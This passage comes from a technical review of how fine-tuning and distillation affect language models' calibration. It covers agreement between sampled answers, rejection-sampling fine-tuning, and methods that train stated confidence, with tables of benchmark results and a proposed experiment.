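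Agreement also depends on the sampling temperature. Li and colleagues found that raising the temperature made single answers to mathematics problems less accurate but made the majority vote over many samples more accurate. The vote was often most accurate near a temperature of 1. Higher temperatures also required more samples before the vote stabilized. Any comparison of a model before and after fine-tuning therefore has to use the same temperature.

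Drawing more samples reduces only the error in estimating agreement. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has an agreement of 1 however many samples a researcher draws. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calibrates a confidence score to agreement without using known answers. It treats the remaining difference between agreement and correctness as a separate term, which the method's guarantee doesn't cover.

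### Different solutions and different answers

A model can lose variety in how it solves a question without losing variety in its answers. If every trace r ends in one definite answer a, the uncertainty about the trace splits into two parts:

$$H(r\mid x)=H(a\mid x)+H(r\mid a,x)$$

H(a | x) measures the variety of final answers, and H(r | a, x) measures the variety among traces that reach the same answer. Agreement depends only on the final answers. Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra half the time and by trial and error the other half, and always gets 42. If fine-tuning leaves only the algebra, the traces become less varied, but agreement stays at 1. Counts of distinct solutions and measures of similar wording therefore can't show by themselves that agreement has changed.

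### An example with three answers

Suppose a model gives three answers to a question with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and fine-tuning changes the shares to 0.9, 0.07 and 0.03. Its confidence in the leading answer rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The table shows the effect of this change depending on which answer is correct. The squared error is the question's contribution to the Brier score, and the last column gives the chance that at least one of 16 samples is correct.

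| Right answer | Its share: before, after | Squared error: before, after | Right at least once in 16: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common | 0.50, 0.90 | 0.25, 0.01 | over 99.9%, over 99.9% |
| Next | 0.30, 0.07 | 0.25, 0.81 | 99.7%, 69% |
| Least common | 0.20, 0.03 | 0.25, 0.81 | 97%, 39% |

When outputs become less varied, agreement between samples is a much more accurate measure of confidence if the most common answer is right. But if that answer is wrong, the model repeats the mistake in nine samples out of ten, so a user who trusts agreement above 0.8 will now accept it.

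Suppose the leading answer's share of the samples, used as the model's confidence, rises from 0.5 to 0.9 on each of 1,000 questions, and that the leading answer is right on a fraction m of them. The gap between confidence and accuracy goes from |0.5 − m| to |0.9 − m|, and the Brier score goes from 0.25 to 0.81 − 0.8m. Both improve only if m is above 0.7. A model whose leading answers are right half the time starts out perfectly calibrated and becomes overconfident by 0.4. If they are right 85% of the time, the model goes from underconfident by 0.35 to overconfident by 0.05.

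Fine-tuning can also raise m, which is its purpose. If accuracy rose from 50% to 90% along with agreement, the model would remain calibrated.

The filter can produce a change of this size without raising accuracy when a developer samples only one solution per question, as in the earlier example of questions that a model can't tell apart. Suppose the right answer is A for 50% of these questions, B for 30% and C for 20%, and the model initially samples the answers in those proportions. After k rounds, each answer's share is proportional to its starting value raised to the power k + 1. A's share rises from 0.5 to 0.66 after one round and 0.92 after four, although A is still right on only half of the questions.

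### Variety after self-training

In 2023, Yuan and colleagues found fewer distinct solutions from the larger LLaMA than from the smaller one, an early sign of limited variety. They sampled these solutions before RFT, so the counts show how little variety there was to learn from, not how much RFT removed.

RFT does only one round of sampling and training, as *V-STaR* (2024) points out. Research on self-improvement follows models through several rounds, which give any loss of variety more chance to build up. *Progress or Regress?* (2024) compared three iterative methods, including supervised fine-tuning and the preference method DPO. It measured how many word sequences differed between solutions and how similar the solutions were in meaning. Variety fell steadily under all three methods, among both correct and incorrect solutions. More uniform incorrect solutions could mean more agreement on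 wrong answers, but these measures don't show whether that happened, because they compare text and similar solutions can still end in different numbers.

*Mind the Gap* (2024) found that the decline depends on the filter. It trained Qwen-1.5 7B repeatedly on its own GSM8K solutions and measured pass@k, the share of questions on which at least one of k samples is right. Pass@k fell over the rounds when the larger Qwen-1.5-72B judged which solutions to keep, but not when they were selected using known answers. The paper attributes this to the imperfect judge accepting some wrong answers, which the model's outputs then concentrate on.

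This result favours ordinary RFT, which usually checks solutions against known answers. But pass@k measures only whether at least one of the sampled answers is right. If the model started giving the same wrong answer instead of several different ones, agreement would rise on the questions it gets wrong, but pass@k would not fall.

The most detailed recent figures come from Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*. They gave Qwen2.5-7B geometry problems with a written list of the facts in each diagram, and fine-tuned it on its own correct solutions. Plain RFT used either all correct traces that passed a length check or a targeted mixture. For a "diversity-trained" version, they kept up to four traces per hard problem, chosen to vary in source and length. For each easier problem, they kept the two traces that a separate checking model scored highest.

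The table gives accuracy for the single most probable solution (greedy decoding), accuracy for the majority answer among 16 samples, and coverage (pass@16). The figures for plain RFT come from two training runs, and those for the diversity-trained model are averages.

| Model | Problems | Greedy | Majority | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | Easy and medium | 51.8% | 61.1% | 89.9% |
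| Plain RFT, all traces | Easy and medium | 60.1%, 55.7% | not reported | not reported |
| Diversity-trained | Easy and medium | 57.3% | 66.8% | 90.4% |
| Before fine-tuning | Hard | not reported | 41.8% | not reported |
| Plain RFT, targeted | Hard | 42.9%, 37.0% | not reported | not reported |
| Diversity-trained | Hard | 39.0% | 48.2% | 81.9% |

If a model gave 16 identical answers to every problem, its majority accuracy and coverage would be equal. On the easy and medium problems, the two measures were 29 points apart before fine-tuning and 24 points apart in the diversity-trained model, so that model's answers still varied a great deal. It gained more than 5 points in majority accuracy without losing coverage.

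These scores don't show how much agreement changed. A right answer counts towards coverage whether it gets one vote or ten, and a wrong majority counts as an error whether it is narrow or unanimous. Yue and Qu didn't measure calibration. They also didn't report majority accuracy or coverage for plain RFT, so it is unknown whether choosing varied traces preserved variety that plain RFT would have lost. Even the greedy scores are hard to compare, because the two plain runs differ by 4 to 6 points and the same model's greedy score could shift by about 3 points depending on how the software grouped the problems.

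The diversity-trained model did much worse on HardShift441, a set of 441 problems, most of which a reference solver had failed. Its majority accuracy was 33.6% and its coverage 68.9%. On roughly 90 problems, the right answer appeared only once or twice in 16 samples, and the majority vote never chose it. Doubling the samples from 8 to 16 raised coverage by almost 9 points but majority accuracy by only 0.5. More samples give a better estimate of agreement, but they rarely correct the majority vote when the model's most common answer is wrong.

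Training on correct traces can also reduce agreement on wrong answers. In a smaller experiment, Yue and Qu built 1,011 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected solution to the same problem. Fine-tuning on the preferred solutions alone and training on the pairs with DPO both reduced the share of samples that gave the most common wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues' medical audit also fits poorly with a general rise in agreement, because the right option's average share fell slightly after distillation on questions where it already had the most votes.

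### How well agreement predicts correctness

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested how well agreement between sampled answers works as a confidence signal in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course each collected 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1, or 265,000 in total. The questions came from two tests, GPQA Diamond and AIME. Each test was run with six combinations of model and prompt, giving twelve sets of results.

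In all twelve, higher agreement went with a higher chance that the majority answer was right. The rank correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, and Ding calls the relationship positive but weak. A rank correlation with a right-or-wrong outcome usually can't get close to 1, however, so these values look worse than they are. If the majority answer is right on a fraction m of questions, a correlation ρ implies

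$$\text{AUROC}\ \le\ \frac12+\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{12\,m(1-m)}}$$

The upper limit is 0.87 for the highest correlation (GPT-4.1 mini on AIME) and 0.62 for the lowest (the full GPT-4.1 on GPQA). Agreement may have separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well on the mathematics problems, but it separated them poorly on the science questions.

The table gives the GPQA results. The "constant" column shows the Brier score from using the model's overall accuracy as its confidence on every question. The last column shows the share of majority answers that were wrong when agreement was at least 80%. GPT-4.1 mini appears several times because different participants tested it on different questions.

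| Model and comparison | Mean agreement | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | Brier, constant | Wrong at 80% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 0.76 | 40% | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 50% |
| Mini, against nano | 0.83 | 51% | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 43% |
| Mini, direct answer | 0.80 | 52% | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 39% |
| Mini, step by step | 0.79 | 58% | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 28% |
| Mini, against GPT-4.1 | 0.82 | 52% | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 36% |
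| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 48% |

In every row, ECE is almost exactly mean agreement minus accuracy, so nearly all of the error is overconfidence. Agreement contains some information about which answers are right, but using the constant as the probability for every question gives a better Brier score in every row.

The last two rows show what can happen when answers become less varied but no more accurate. On the same questions, GPT-4.1's sampled answers agreed with each other more than GPT-4.1 mini's but were slightly less accurate, and their agreement correlated less with correctness (0.20 against 0.35). When Ding repeated the comparison on 48 GPQA questions with recorded model versions, both models were right 48% of the time, and GPT-4.1's answers again agreed more. Its ECE was also higher, though with so few questions that difference could be due to chance. Ding suggests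 that later training may have concentrated the model's probability on one answer, but the study can't identify the cause.

Asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step had a more favourable effect. Its accuracy rose by about 6 points while its mean agreement hardly changed, so accuracy moved closer to agreement and ECE fell from 0.30 to 0.22. Calibration improved in a similar way when the DeepSeek students were tested on AIME, where accuracy moved closer to stated confidence.

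On 28% of the GPQA questions given to GPT-4.1, every participant who ran the question got strong agreement on a wrong answer. Some of these errors may be mistakes in the answer key, and others may come from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content in every order on only 56% of them. Agreement on a letter can therefore partly reflect a preference for that letter's position in the list.

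Ding's main audit did not include reasoning-trained models. The closest evidence is a small check of three Claude models, which reason internally even when asked for a direct answer. With ten samples for each of 48 GPQA questions, the correlations were 0.29 for Haiku 4.5, 0.74 for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.44 for Opus 4.7. Sonnet's correlation was higher than any in the main audit, so agreement may sometimes be a good signal in such models. Opus's answers agreed the most, at 0.94 on average, but Opus was less accurate than Sonnet and had a higher ECE. With so few questions and samples, the ranking of the three models is uncertain.

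### Questions on which agreement is too low

Agreement can also understate accuracy. Xi and colleagues compared the share of samples giving each answer with the score from their probe of the model's internal activations. On the 13.4% of questions where the probe's average score was far above the answer's share, the share understated accuracy by 0.38, while the probe's score was close to the actual accuracy. The 0.38 gap doesn't describe agreement in general, because it covers only questions where the two measures disagreed strongly.

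One possible cause is how software groups free-text answers. If four samples say "John F. Kennedy", three "JFK" and three "Kennedy", all ten may be right, but exact text matching gives an agreement of 0.4. Fine-tuning that standardizes how a model writes answers would raise measured agreement on such questions and improve calibration, even if the meaning of the answers stayed the same. Numerical answers are easier to group, so mathematics is a better test of whether RFT reduces variety.

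The probe was no better than agreement at choosing among a question's sampled answers, where Xi and colleagues found that it nearly tied with the majority vote. It also failed to detect consistent mistakes. On multiple-choice questions where a model gave the same wrong answer in every order of the options, the probe's average score was 0.67, and the other confidence signals were between 0.65 and 0.89. Replacing agreement with another signal may therefore help most where agreement is too low, and do little where the model is consistently wrong.

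### Filtering by agreement

Some developers choose training traces by agreement. If a filter kept only majority answers without checking them, agreement would become a circular measure of confidence, because high agreement would partly reflect the training target. In the three-answer example, the developer would train on the leading answer whether it was right or wrong, and the student's agreement would approach 1 either way.

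Tencent's *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a milder version for a model that reasons about physical scenes. After a first stage of reinforcement learning, the developers sampled four traces per question and kept those whose final answer passed an automatic check against a reference and whose reasoning a language model approved. They also favoured questions on which the retained traces agreed, treating agreement as a sign of reliable reasoning rather than a lucky guess. They then fine-tuned the model again from its pretrained checkpoint on the roughly one million traces that remained.

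The check against a reference makes the circularity only partial, because it removes traces that agree on a wrong answer. For multiple-choice questions, all traces that pass the check give the same answer, so the agreement rule can add something only if it also counts the rejected samples. It then favours questions that the model solves every time. A strict rule requiring four correct answers out of four would keep 66% of the questions with a 90% success rate and 6% of those with a 50% success rate, while the ordinary rule of at least one correct answer would keep nearly 100% and 94%. Under the strict rule, the student would see very few questions on which its starting model was uncertain.

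Agreement on an answer is also weak evidence that the reasoning was sound. Yue and Qu had GPT-5.4 examine one solution with a correct answer for each of 195 geometry problems, without telling it which answers were right. It judged that the given facts supported only 12 of the solutions, although the right answer had appeared at least three times on 125 of the problems. GPT-5.4 may have been too strict, since about 12% of its rejections involved details that the written description of the diagram left unclear. Human reviewers agreed with all 20 of the verdicts they checked, including the 12 favourable ones.

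### Measuring agreement before and after fine-tuning

None of these studies reports the ECE of agreement for one model before and after RFT. The medical audit comes closest, if its unspecified confidence score was agreement, but its model was trained on another model's traces. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measured several confidence scores before and after ordinary supervised fine-tuning and found that the changes varied widely. Its main metric, PRR, measures how well a score ranks outputs and, like AUROC, can't show whether the score is too high.

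A direct experiment would start from one checkpoint, such as Qwen2.5-7B, and sample the same number of solutions to each training question. The researcher would then fine-tune three copies on equal numbers of traces:

1. correct traces only, as in RFT
2. traces drawn at random from the questions that have at least one correct trace
3. traces drawn at random from all of the questions

Fine-tuning a copy of the model on random samples of its own traces from all of the questions should barely change how often it gives each answer, because it is learning to reproduce its own outputs. If agreement rose in this copy, the cause would be fine-tuning itself, for example through overfitting. Comparing it with a copy trained on random traces from only the questions that survive filtering would show the effect of losing the hardest questions. Comparing that second copy with one trained on only the correct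 traces from the same questions would show the effect of discarding wrong answers.

The researcher would sample 64 answers per test question from the original model and each copy, using the same temperature and length limit. The test would cover new questions of the same kind, harder mathematics and factual questions. The researcher would use half of the samples to identify the most common answer and the other half to estimate its share. The results should include mean agreement and majority accuracy alongside ECE, Brier score and AUROC, to show whether confidence or accuracy changed. Separate results for questions where the original model's most common answer was wrong would be the most informative. If RFT raised that answer's share from 0.5 to 0.9, filtering would have made the model more confident in its mistake.

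Each copy would need several training runs, because Yue and Qu's plain RFT runs differed by 4 to 6 points. The researcher should also test every epoch, since PRR fell by as much as 0.29 from one epoch to the next in *Confident in a Confidence Score*. Repeating the test at higher temperatures would show whether the lost variety can be recovered. If a higher temperature restored calibration without lowering majority accuracy, RFT would mainly have sharpened the model's distribution, and developers could correct for it without retraining.

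## How a student acquires its stated confidence from its training traces

A student trained on traces that include a stated confidence tends to reproduce the values in those traces, whether or not its own accuracy supports them. Changing only these values in the traces can greatly improve the student's calibration while leaving its accuracy almost the same. The student best learns the values that it can predict from the question and its own reasoning.

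### Copying the confidence of a stronger teacher

When the training examples include a stated confidence c after the trace r and the answer a, the fine-tuning loss gains a third term, −log p(c | x, r, a). This term is lowest when the student states each value as often as the teacher did after similar traces and answers. The student's own accuracy doesn't appear in the loss.

Suppose a teacher answers 90% of some group of questions correctly and states 90% confidence each time. A student that learns to state 90% but solves only 60% of these questions is overconfident by 30 points, although its teacher was perfectly calibrated. If the teacher is miscalibrated too, the errors add up:

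$$\text{conf}_S-\text{acc}_S=(\text{conf}_S-\text{conf}_T)+(\text{conf}_T-\text{acc}_T)+(\text{acc}_T-\text{acc}_S)$$

Here S is the student and T the teacher. The right-hand side adds the student's departure from the teacher's confidence, the teacher's own overconfidence and the difference in accuracy. In Zeng and colleagues' SimpleQA results, the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek student was overconfident by about 70 points. Of those points, 22 come from the student being less accurate than its teacher, DeepSeek-R1, and 32 from R1's own overconfidence. The other 15 come from the student stating higher confidence than R1, so copying can't fully explain the student's overconfidence. DeepSeek's traces also probably contained few percentages to copy.

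A student could in principle avoid the problem, because its stated confidence depends on the trace it has just written. If its training data paired confused traces with low confidence, it could learn to state low confidence when its own traces are confused. But a capable teacher writes few confused traces on questions it finds easy, and a correctness filter removes many of those.

### Changing only the confidence labels

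Xi and colleagues ran a controlled test with a method called Probe-SD. They had the finished Qwen3-14B answer each of 15,000 TriviaQA questions 20 times and state a confidence from 1 to 100 with each answer. Their probe of the model's internal activations then estimated the chance that each answer was right. They replaced the stated confidence with this estimate, both after the answer and wherever the trace mentioned a confidence, and left all other text unchanged.

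In one trace, the model wrongly named York as the first UK city to be a European City of Culture and gave a confidence of 85. The probe's estimate was 66, so the training example keeps the answer York but changes the confidence to 66. Another language model checked that the wording suited the new number, and the researchers kept at most one suitable trace per question. They fine-tuned the Qwen3-14B base checkpoint on 10,000 of these traces, including many with wrong answers.

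The table compares students trained on different confidence labels. "Success rate" is the share of a question's samples that were correct. The last three columns are averages over EntityQuestions, NQ-open and SimpleQA, which supplied no training questions. Except where noted, the researchers tripled the weight of the final confidence tokens in the loss.

| Model or training labels | ECE, TriviaQA | Accuracy, other sets | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
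|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, the source of the traces | 0.178 | 25.8% | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Original confidence, normal weight | 0.159 | 28.1% | 0.522 | 0.723 |
| Probe, normal weight | 0.033 | 28.0% | 0.129 | 0.768 |
| Probe | 0.024 | 27.9% | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Probe, averaged over the question's samples | 0.012 | 28.0% | 0.099 | 0.785 |
| Success rate | 0.093 | 27.8% | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Agreement | 0.063 | 28.1% | 0.236 | 0.753 |

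The two rows with normal weight differ only in their confidence labels. Replacing the original confidence with the probe's estimate lowered ECE on the unfamiliar sets from 0.522 to 0.129, with no meaningful change in accuracy. The extra weight lowered it only a little further, to 0.113. The student trained on the original labels was therefore overconfident mainly because of the confidence values in its traces.

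That student also reproduced the source model's confidence question by question. On the tenth of TriviaQA questions where Qwen3-14B stated the least confidence, its stated confidence averaged 68%, but only 14% of its answers were right. On the same questions, the student trained on Qwen3-14B's original confidence averaged 76% confidence, while the one trained on probe labels averaged 30%. Even on SimpleQA, the first student's confidence correlated more strongly with Qwen3-14B's stated confidence (0.76) than with the probe's estimate (0.47). The second student's confidence correlated more strongly with the probe's estimate (0.76) than with Qwen3-14B's stated confidence (0.49).

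With the probe labels, the starting checkpoint had little effect on calibration. Xi and colleagues found an ECE of 0.113 on the unfamiliar sets when they trained the base checkpoint on the relabelled data, and 0.135 when they trained the finished Qwen3-14B on the same data.

The students were the same size as their teacher and about 2 points more accurate, so the experiment doesn't test a student that is weaker than its teacher. On TriviaQA, almost all of this gain came from the students mentioning the right answer more often while reasoning. The last term of the equation above was slightly negative, and nearly all of the copied error came from the teacher's own overconfidence.

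### Confidence in the trace and after the answer

Training can also change the stated confidence separately from the reasoning. Xi and colleagues compared their method with ConfTuner, which trains only the confidence stated after the answer. ConfTuner's ECE of 0.125 on the unfamiliar sets was nearly as good as their method's, and its AUROC of 0.815 was higher.

About 22% of responses stated a confidence within the trace as well as at the end. ConfTuner's final number differed from the earlier one by more than 20 points in 28% of these responses, compared with 0.5% for the original model and 0.1% for Probe-SD. A model can therefore reason as though it were sure of an answer and then give a calibrated number that contradicts its reasoning.

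### Which labels a student can learn

Students trained on success rates were much worse calibrated than students trained on the probe's estimates, even though the success rate predicted the model's accuracy on new samples of the training questions more closely than the probe did. This suggests that students do not simply copy labels. If they did, the most accurate labels should have produced the best-calibrated student.

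The same thing happened on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The success rate was typically within 0.07 of a training question's accuracy, while the probe was typically off by about 0.26. But the student trained on success rates had an ECE of 0.109, worse than the original model's 0.085, while the student trained on probe labels had one of 0.023. Each student answered 84% of the questions correctly.

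Part of the explanation may be the way models learn numbers written as text. Cross-entropy trains a model to reproduce the distribution of the labels, not their average. Suppose a student can't tell two equal-sized groups of questions apart, and the labels are 95% for one group and 5% for the other. The loss is lowest when the student writes "95%" half the time and "5%" half the time. If the student answers half of the questions correctly, its Brier score is 0.45, compared with 0.25 if it always stated 50%.

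Success rates are especially prone to this problem because they cluster at 0 and 1. The probe's labels are less extreme, and averaging them over a question's samples removes more of the variation. The averaged labels gave Qwen its lowest ECE on the unfamiliar sets. The gain was larger for Ministral-3-8B, whose ECE fell from 0.140 to 0.089.

Xi and colleagues tested this in part by separating the labels' values from their order. They trained one student on the probe's less extreme values, assigned in the order of the success rates. Its ECE on TriviaQA was 0.047, about half that of the student trained on success rates, but its ECE on the unfamiliar sets was no better (0.233 against 0.228). They trained another student on the success-rate values, assigned in the probe's order, and its ECE on the unfamiliar sets fell to 0.145. Less extreme values therefore improve calibration on familiar questions,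 but how well calibration transfers to other questions depends mostly on which traces get the higher labels.

The researchers' explanation is that the probe computes its estimate from the model's own activations, so the student has similar information when it learns to predict the label. A success rate also depends on things that the activations don't reveal, such as whether a plausible memory is correct. The student can memorize these differences for its training questions but can't apply them to new ones. In support of this, students fitted labels more closely during training when the labels followed the probe's order. Questions that the models answered correctly less than 5% of the time accounted for 92% of the improvement in Brier score of the student given the probe's order over the one trained on success rates.

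Results with agreement labels are more direct evidence that students don't simply copy their labels. On the 13.4% of TriviaQA test questions where agreement understated accuracy most, a student that copied its labels would have been underconfident by about 38 points, but the student trained on agreement was overconfident by about 4. On the 20% of questions where agreement and the probe differed most, its confidence was on average 0.42 away from agreement but only 0.13 away from the probe, which was not used in its training. The figures in Xi and colleagues' appendix contradict their main text, which states that this student inherits the error in its labels.

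Students thus seem to learn a rule that connects the labels to information they can use. If the teacher always sounds sure, the rule is easy to learn but wrong. Students can learn a much better, though imperfect, rule when the labels follow something in the model's activations. The probe's ECE on the unfamiliar sets was 0.062, still lower than that of the student trained on it. Like the probe, the student failed to detect consistent mistakes.

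### Filtering out the low labels

A student can't learn when to state low confidence if its training data contain almost no low values. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tested what happens when a correctness filter removes them. The experiment used Gemma 3 4B, a small instruct model from Google. Its design and decision rules were pre-registered (fixed before the results were known).

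Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions and turned the number of correct ones into a confidence label, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The planned filter kept only questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid training the model on false answers. Cacioli then fine-tuned the model on each remaining question with its most common answer and label. The answers were short and had no reasoning traces.

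The model got all ten samples right on 963 questions, all ten wrong on 729, and a mix on only 308. The filter kept 1,107 questions, including all 963 with ten correct samples. As a result, 87% of the remaining questions were labeled 95%, and none was labeled 5%. The table shows results on 1,000 new TriviaQA questions for this version and for a later one without the filter.

| Model | AUROC | Accuracy | Answers at near-maximum confidence |
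|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.554 | 57.2% | 97.7% |
| Fine-tuned with the filter | 0.509 | 49.6% | 98.4% |
| Fine-tuned without the filter | 0.774 | 49.7% | 49.8% |

After training on filtered traces, the model's confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones. AUROC fell by more than chance would explain, with a 95% interval for the drop of 0.027 to 0.077. Under the pre-registered rules, this result ended the study.

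When training kept all 2,000 questions, the model instead stated 5% on 494 of the test questions and 95% on 498. It was right on 22% of the first group and 77% of the second. These figures give an ECE of about 0.18 and a Brier score of about 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a constant confidence. The model's stated confidence was too extreme in both directions, but it was no longer overconfident on average. Answers at these two values are expected from cross-entropy training on labels that were mostly 5% or 95%.

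A control model trained on the same answers, but with the confidence labels shuffled between questions, had an AUROC of 0.501, which is about chance. The labels must therefore be matched to the right questions, in addition to including low values.

Fine-tuning lowered accuracy by about 7.5 points whether or not the training data included wrong answers. But the unfiltered run had almost twice as many examples, so the filter was not the only difference between the runs. The unfiltered run was also exploratory, added after the planned experiment had failed, and used only one model and one random seed.

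This result limits the earlier argument that confidence labels can survive filtering if developers set them from all of a question's samples. Cacioli set the labels that way, so the filter did not affect the labels that remained. The training still failed, because the filter had removed almost every question that deserved a low label.

The labels in Cacioli's method count correct samples, so they come from an answer key, although Cacioli describes the method as compressing agreement between samples into a single stated number. Using an answer key helps explain why the ten-sample signal had an AUROC of 0.999. The trained model kept about 55% of the signal above chance, where chance is an AUROC of 0.5. Cacioli's reported figure of 77.5% doesn't subtract chance.

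### Training confidence on wrong answers

CalibSFT, the method from Wang, Luo and colleagues, keeps wrong answers as examples of low confidence. Its loss treats the two parts of a response separately:

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\beta)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{correct}}\left[\ell_{r,a}\right]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}\left[\ell_{c}\right]$$

Here ℓ_{r,a} is the average loss per token on the reasoning and answer, and ℓ_c is the average loss per token on the confidence. With β at its default of 0.5, the two losses count equally, although the reasoning is far longer. When a response is wrong, its reasoning and answer serve only as context, and only the loss on the confidence tokens updates the model's weights.

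By default, on a question with success rate q, a correct response gets a target confidence of 0.5 + q/2 and a wrong one gets q/2. Correct responses therefore always have targets above 0.5, and wrong ones always have targets below it. A correctness filter, which discards the wrong responses, would remove every target in the lower half of the scale.

Before this training, fewer than 5% of Qwen3-8B's responses stated a value from that half. To counter this, the researchers gave each of the 100 target values 349 examples. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on eight sets of mathematics problems and eight sets of other questions. The table also includes a version trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers.

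| Model | Mathematics: accuracy, ECE, AUROC | Other: accuracy, ECE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 59.3%, 0.344, 0.719 | 45.4%, 0.469, 0.657 |
| Rewarded for correct answers | 64.2%, 0.315, 0.732 | 43.9%, 0.515, 0.642 |
| CalibSFT | 58.5%, 0.142, 0.799 | 46.4%, 0.255, 0.612 |

In mathematics, CalibSFT cut ECE by more than half at nearly the same accuracy and better separated right answers from wrong ones. Average confidence fell from about 94% to at most 73%. Rewarding correct answers left average confidence in the mid-90s, so the small drop in ECE came from higher accuracy.

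On other subjects, the student stated lower confidence but was worse at judging which answers warranted it. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, accuracy stayed at 21%, but ECE improved from 0.641 to 0.257 because the model no longer claimed to be sure of nearly everything. On DROP, a reading test that often requires arithmetic, accuracy was about 80% both before and after CalibSFT, but the Brier score worsened from 0.182 to 0.333.

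A model that chose its confidence uniformly at random between 0 and 1 would also have a Brier score of 0.333, whatever its accuracy:

$$\int_0^1 (c-y)^2\,dc=\frac13\qquad\text{for } y=0\text{ or }1$$

The balanced training labels have almost this uniform distribution. On DROP, the student may therefore have reproduced the spread of its labels without learning which answers should get which value. Its AUROC of 0.583 shows that its confidence was not entirely random, so the exact match is probably partly coincidence. The range of values seems to carry over to new subjects more easily than the ability to assign them correctly.

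That range also persists through later training. After RLCR, the reinforcement learning method that rewards calibrated confidence, the model effectively used about seven confidence values on the non-mathematical sets. Starting RLCR from CalibSFT instead raised this number to about 73 and lowered ECE on these sets from 0.312 to 0.182. A student that learned only high values from its traces may therefore keep them even after training that rewards calibration.

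CalibSFT simultaneously changes the labels, adds low values and balances them, so its overall results don't measure the contribution of wrong answers alone. But they show that a student can learn from the confidence attached to a wrong answer without a large loss of accuracy.

### A small difference in the share of correct traces

An incidental result from Xi and colleagues comes closer to testing a correctness filter on reasoning traces. When Ministral-3-8B was unsure, it tended to write long traces with several conflicting confidence numbers, and their check on wording discarded most of these. Only about 19% of the traces that the probe scored below 0.2 passed the check. Overall, the traces that passed were correct more often than the original samples.

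The researchers then chose 10,000 of the remaining traces in four different ways and trained students on each selection. The table gives the share of correct answers in the training data and the students' ECE, averaged over all four factual sets.

| Selection of traces | Correct answers in training | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original difficulty and accuracy | 61.8% | 0.105 |
| Matched to the original difficulty | 65.5% | 0.112 |
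| Matched to the original difficulty and probe scores | 66.2% | 0.118 |
| Random | 70.0% | 0.123 |

ECE rose steadily with the share of correct answers in the training traces, while accuracy hardly changed. This fits the argument that filtering causes overconfidence, but the differences are small and the selections differ in other ways, including question difficulty. For Qwen3-14B, whose traces the check had barely altered, a random selection and one matched for difficulty and accuracy gave nearly equal results (0.094 and 0.091).

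A full correctness filter would raise the share to 100%. These figures don't show whether ECE would keep rising at the same rate, since a student trained only on correct answers would still see low labels if the probe had been unsure of some of them. Xi and colleagues could test this by applying a correctness filter to their relabelled traces.

### Teachers with extra information

A student can also learn too much certainty from a teacher of equal ability if the teacher sees something the student won't, such as a reference solution or the hint in STaR's rationalization step. If z is the extra information, the doubt it removes is

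$$I(a;z\mid x)=H(a\mid x)-H(a\mid x,z)$$

The student has to answer without z, so this doubt is still there for the student.

Suppose a student can't distinguish between 100 questions, and the answer is A for 70 of them and B for 30. A teacher that is given the solutions answers every question correctly and states 99% confidence. If the student fits these examples perfectly, it answers A 70% of the time and B 30%, always with a stated confidence of 99%. It is right on 58% of the questions, so its stated confidence is 41 points too high. The share of its samples that give an answer would still be a well-calibrated measure of confidence in that answer, since 70% of them are A and A is right for 70% of the questions.

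The training method can distort the answer probabilities as well. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the responses and the teacher supplies target probabilities for each token. Developers often minimise the reverse KL divergence, which measures the mismatch on the student's own outputs. If q_z is the teacher's distribution after seeing z, the best fit for a student that can't see z is

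$$\pi(a\mid x)\propto\exp\left(\mathbb{E}_z\left[\log q_z(a)\right]\right)$$

In the example, suppose the teacher gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 and the other answer 0.01. Ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's outputs would lead the student to give A a probability of 0.70, which matches how often A is right. Training with the reverse KL divergence would lead it to give A 0.86, or 0.94 if the teacher gives the right answer 0.999. The more certain the extra information makes the teacher, the more overconfident a student trained this way becomes.

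The calculation assumes that the student can't work out the missing information and that it answers without reasoning first. With a reasoning trace, the teacher's certainty would also affect the steps before the answer. If the trace teaches the student a method for solving the problem, the student may also become more accurate, which would justify some of its added confidence.

Whether extra information causes overconfidence depends on how the teacher uses it. Cacioli and Wang, Luo and colleagues used known answers to grade the model's own attempts, so a failed attempt could lead to a low confidence label. A teacher that uses the same answers to write a successful solution produces a high confidence label on a question the student may be unable to solve. A developer who generates traces with hints could avoid this by having the model attempt each question without the hint and setting the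 confidence from those attempts.

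## Whether longer reasoning makes confidence more accurate

The DeepSeek students learned different things in training than instruct models did, and they also write much longer traces before stating a confidence. Either difference could explain why the students were better calibrated where they were. On factual questions, the trace itself seems to account for much of the advantage, since instruct models also become better calibrated when they imitate the students' way of reasoning. Reasoning beyond the normal length of a trace helps less reliably and can make a model more confident in wrong answers.

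### Confidence at successive points in the trace

Yoon and colleagues cut each trace at every tenth of its length, from 0% to 100%, and had the model give an answer and a confidence at each cut. They used TriviaQA and NonambigQA because accuracy on these tests changes little when a trace stops early.

When asked which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B gave the right answer, Cleisthenes, wherever its reasoning was stopped, but its confidence varied. Its confidence rose when a supporting detail appeared in the trace, fell when Pericles came up, and rose again once he was ruled out.

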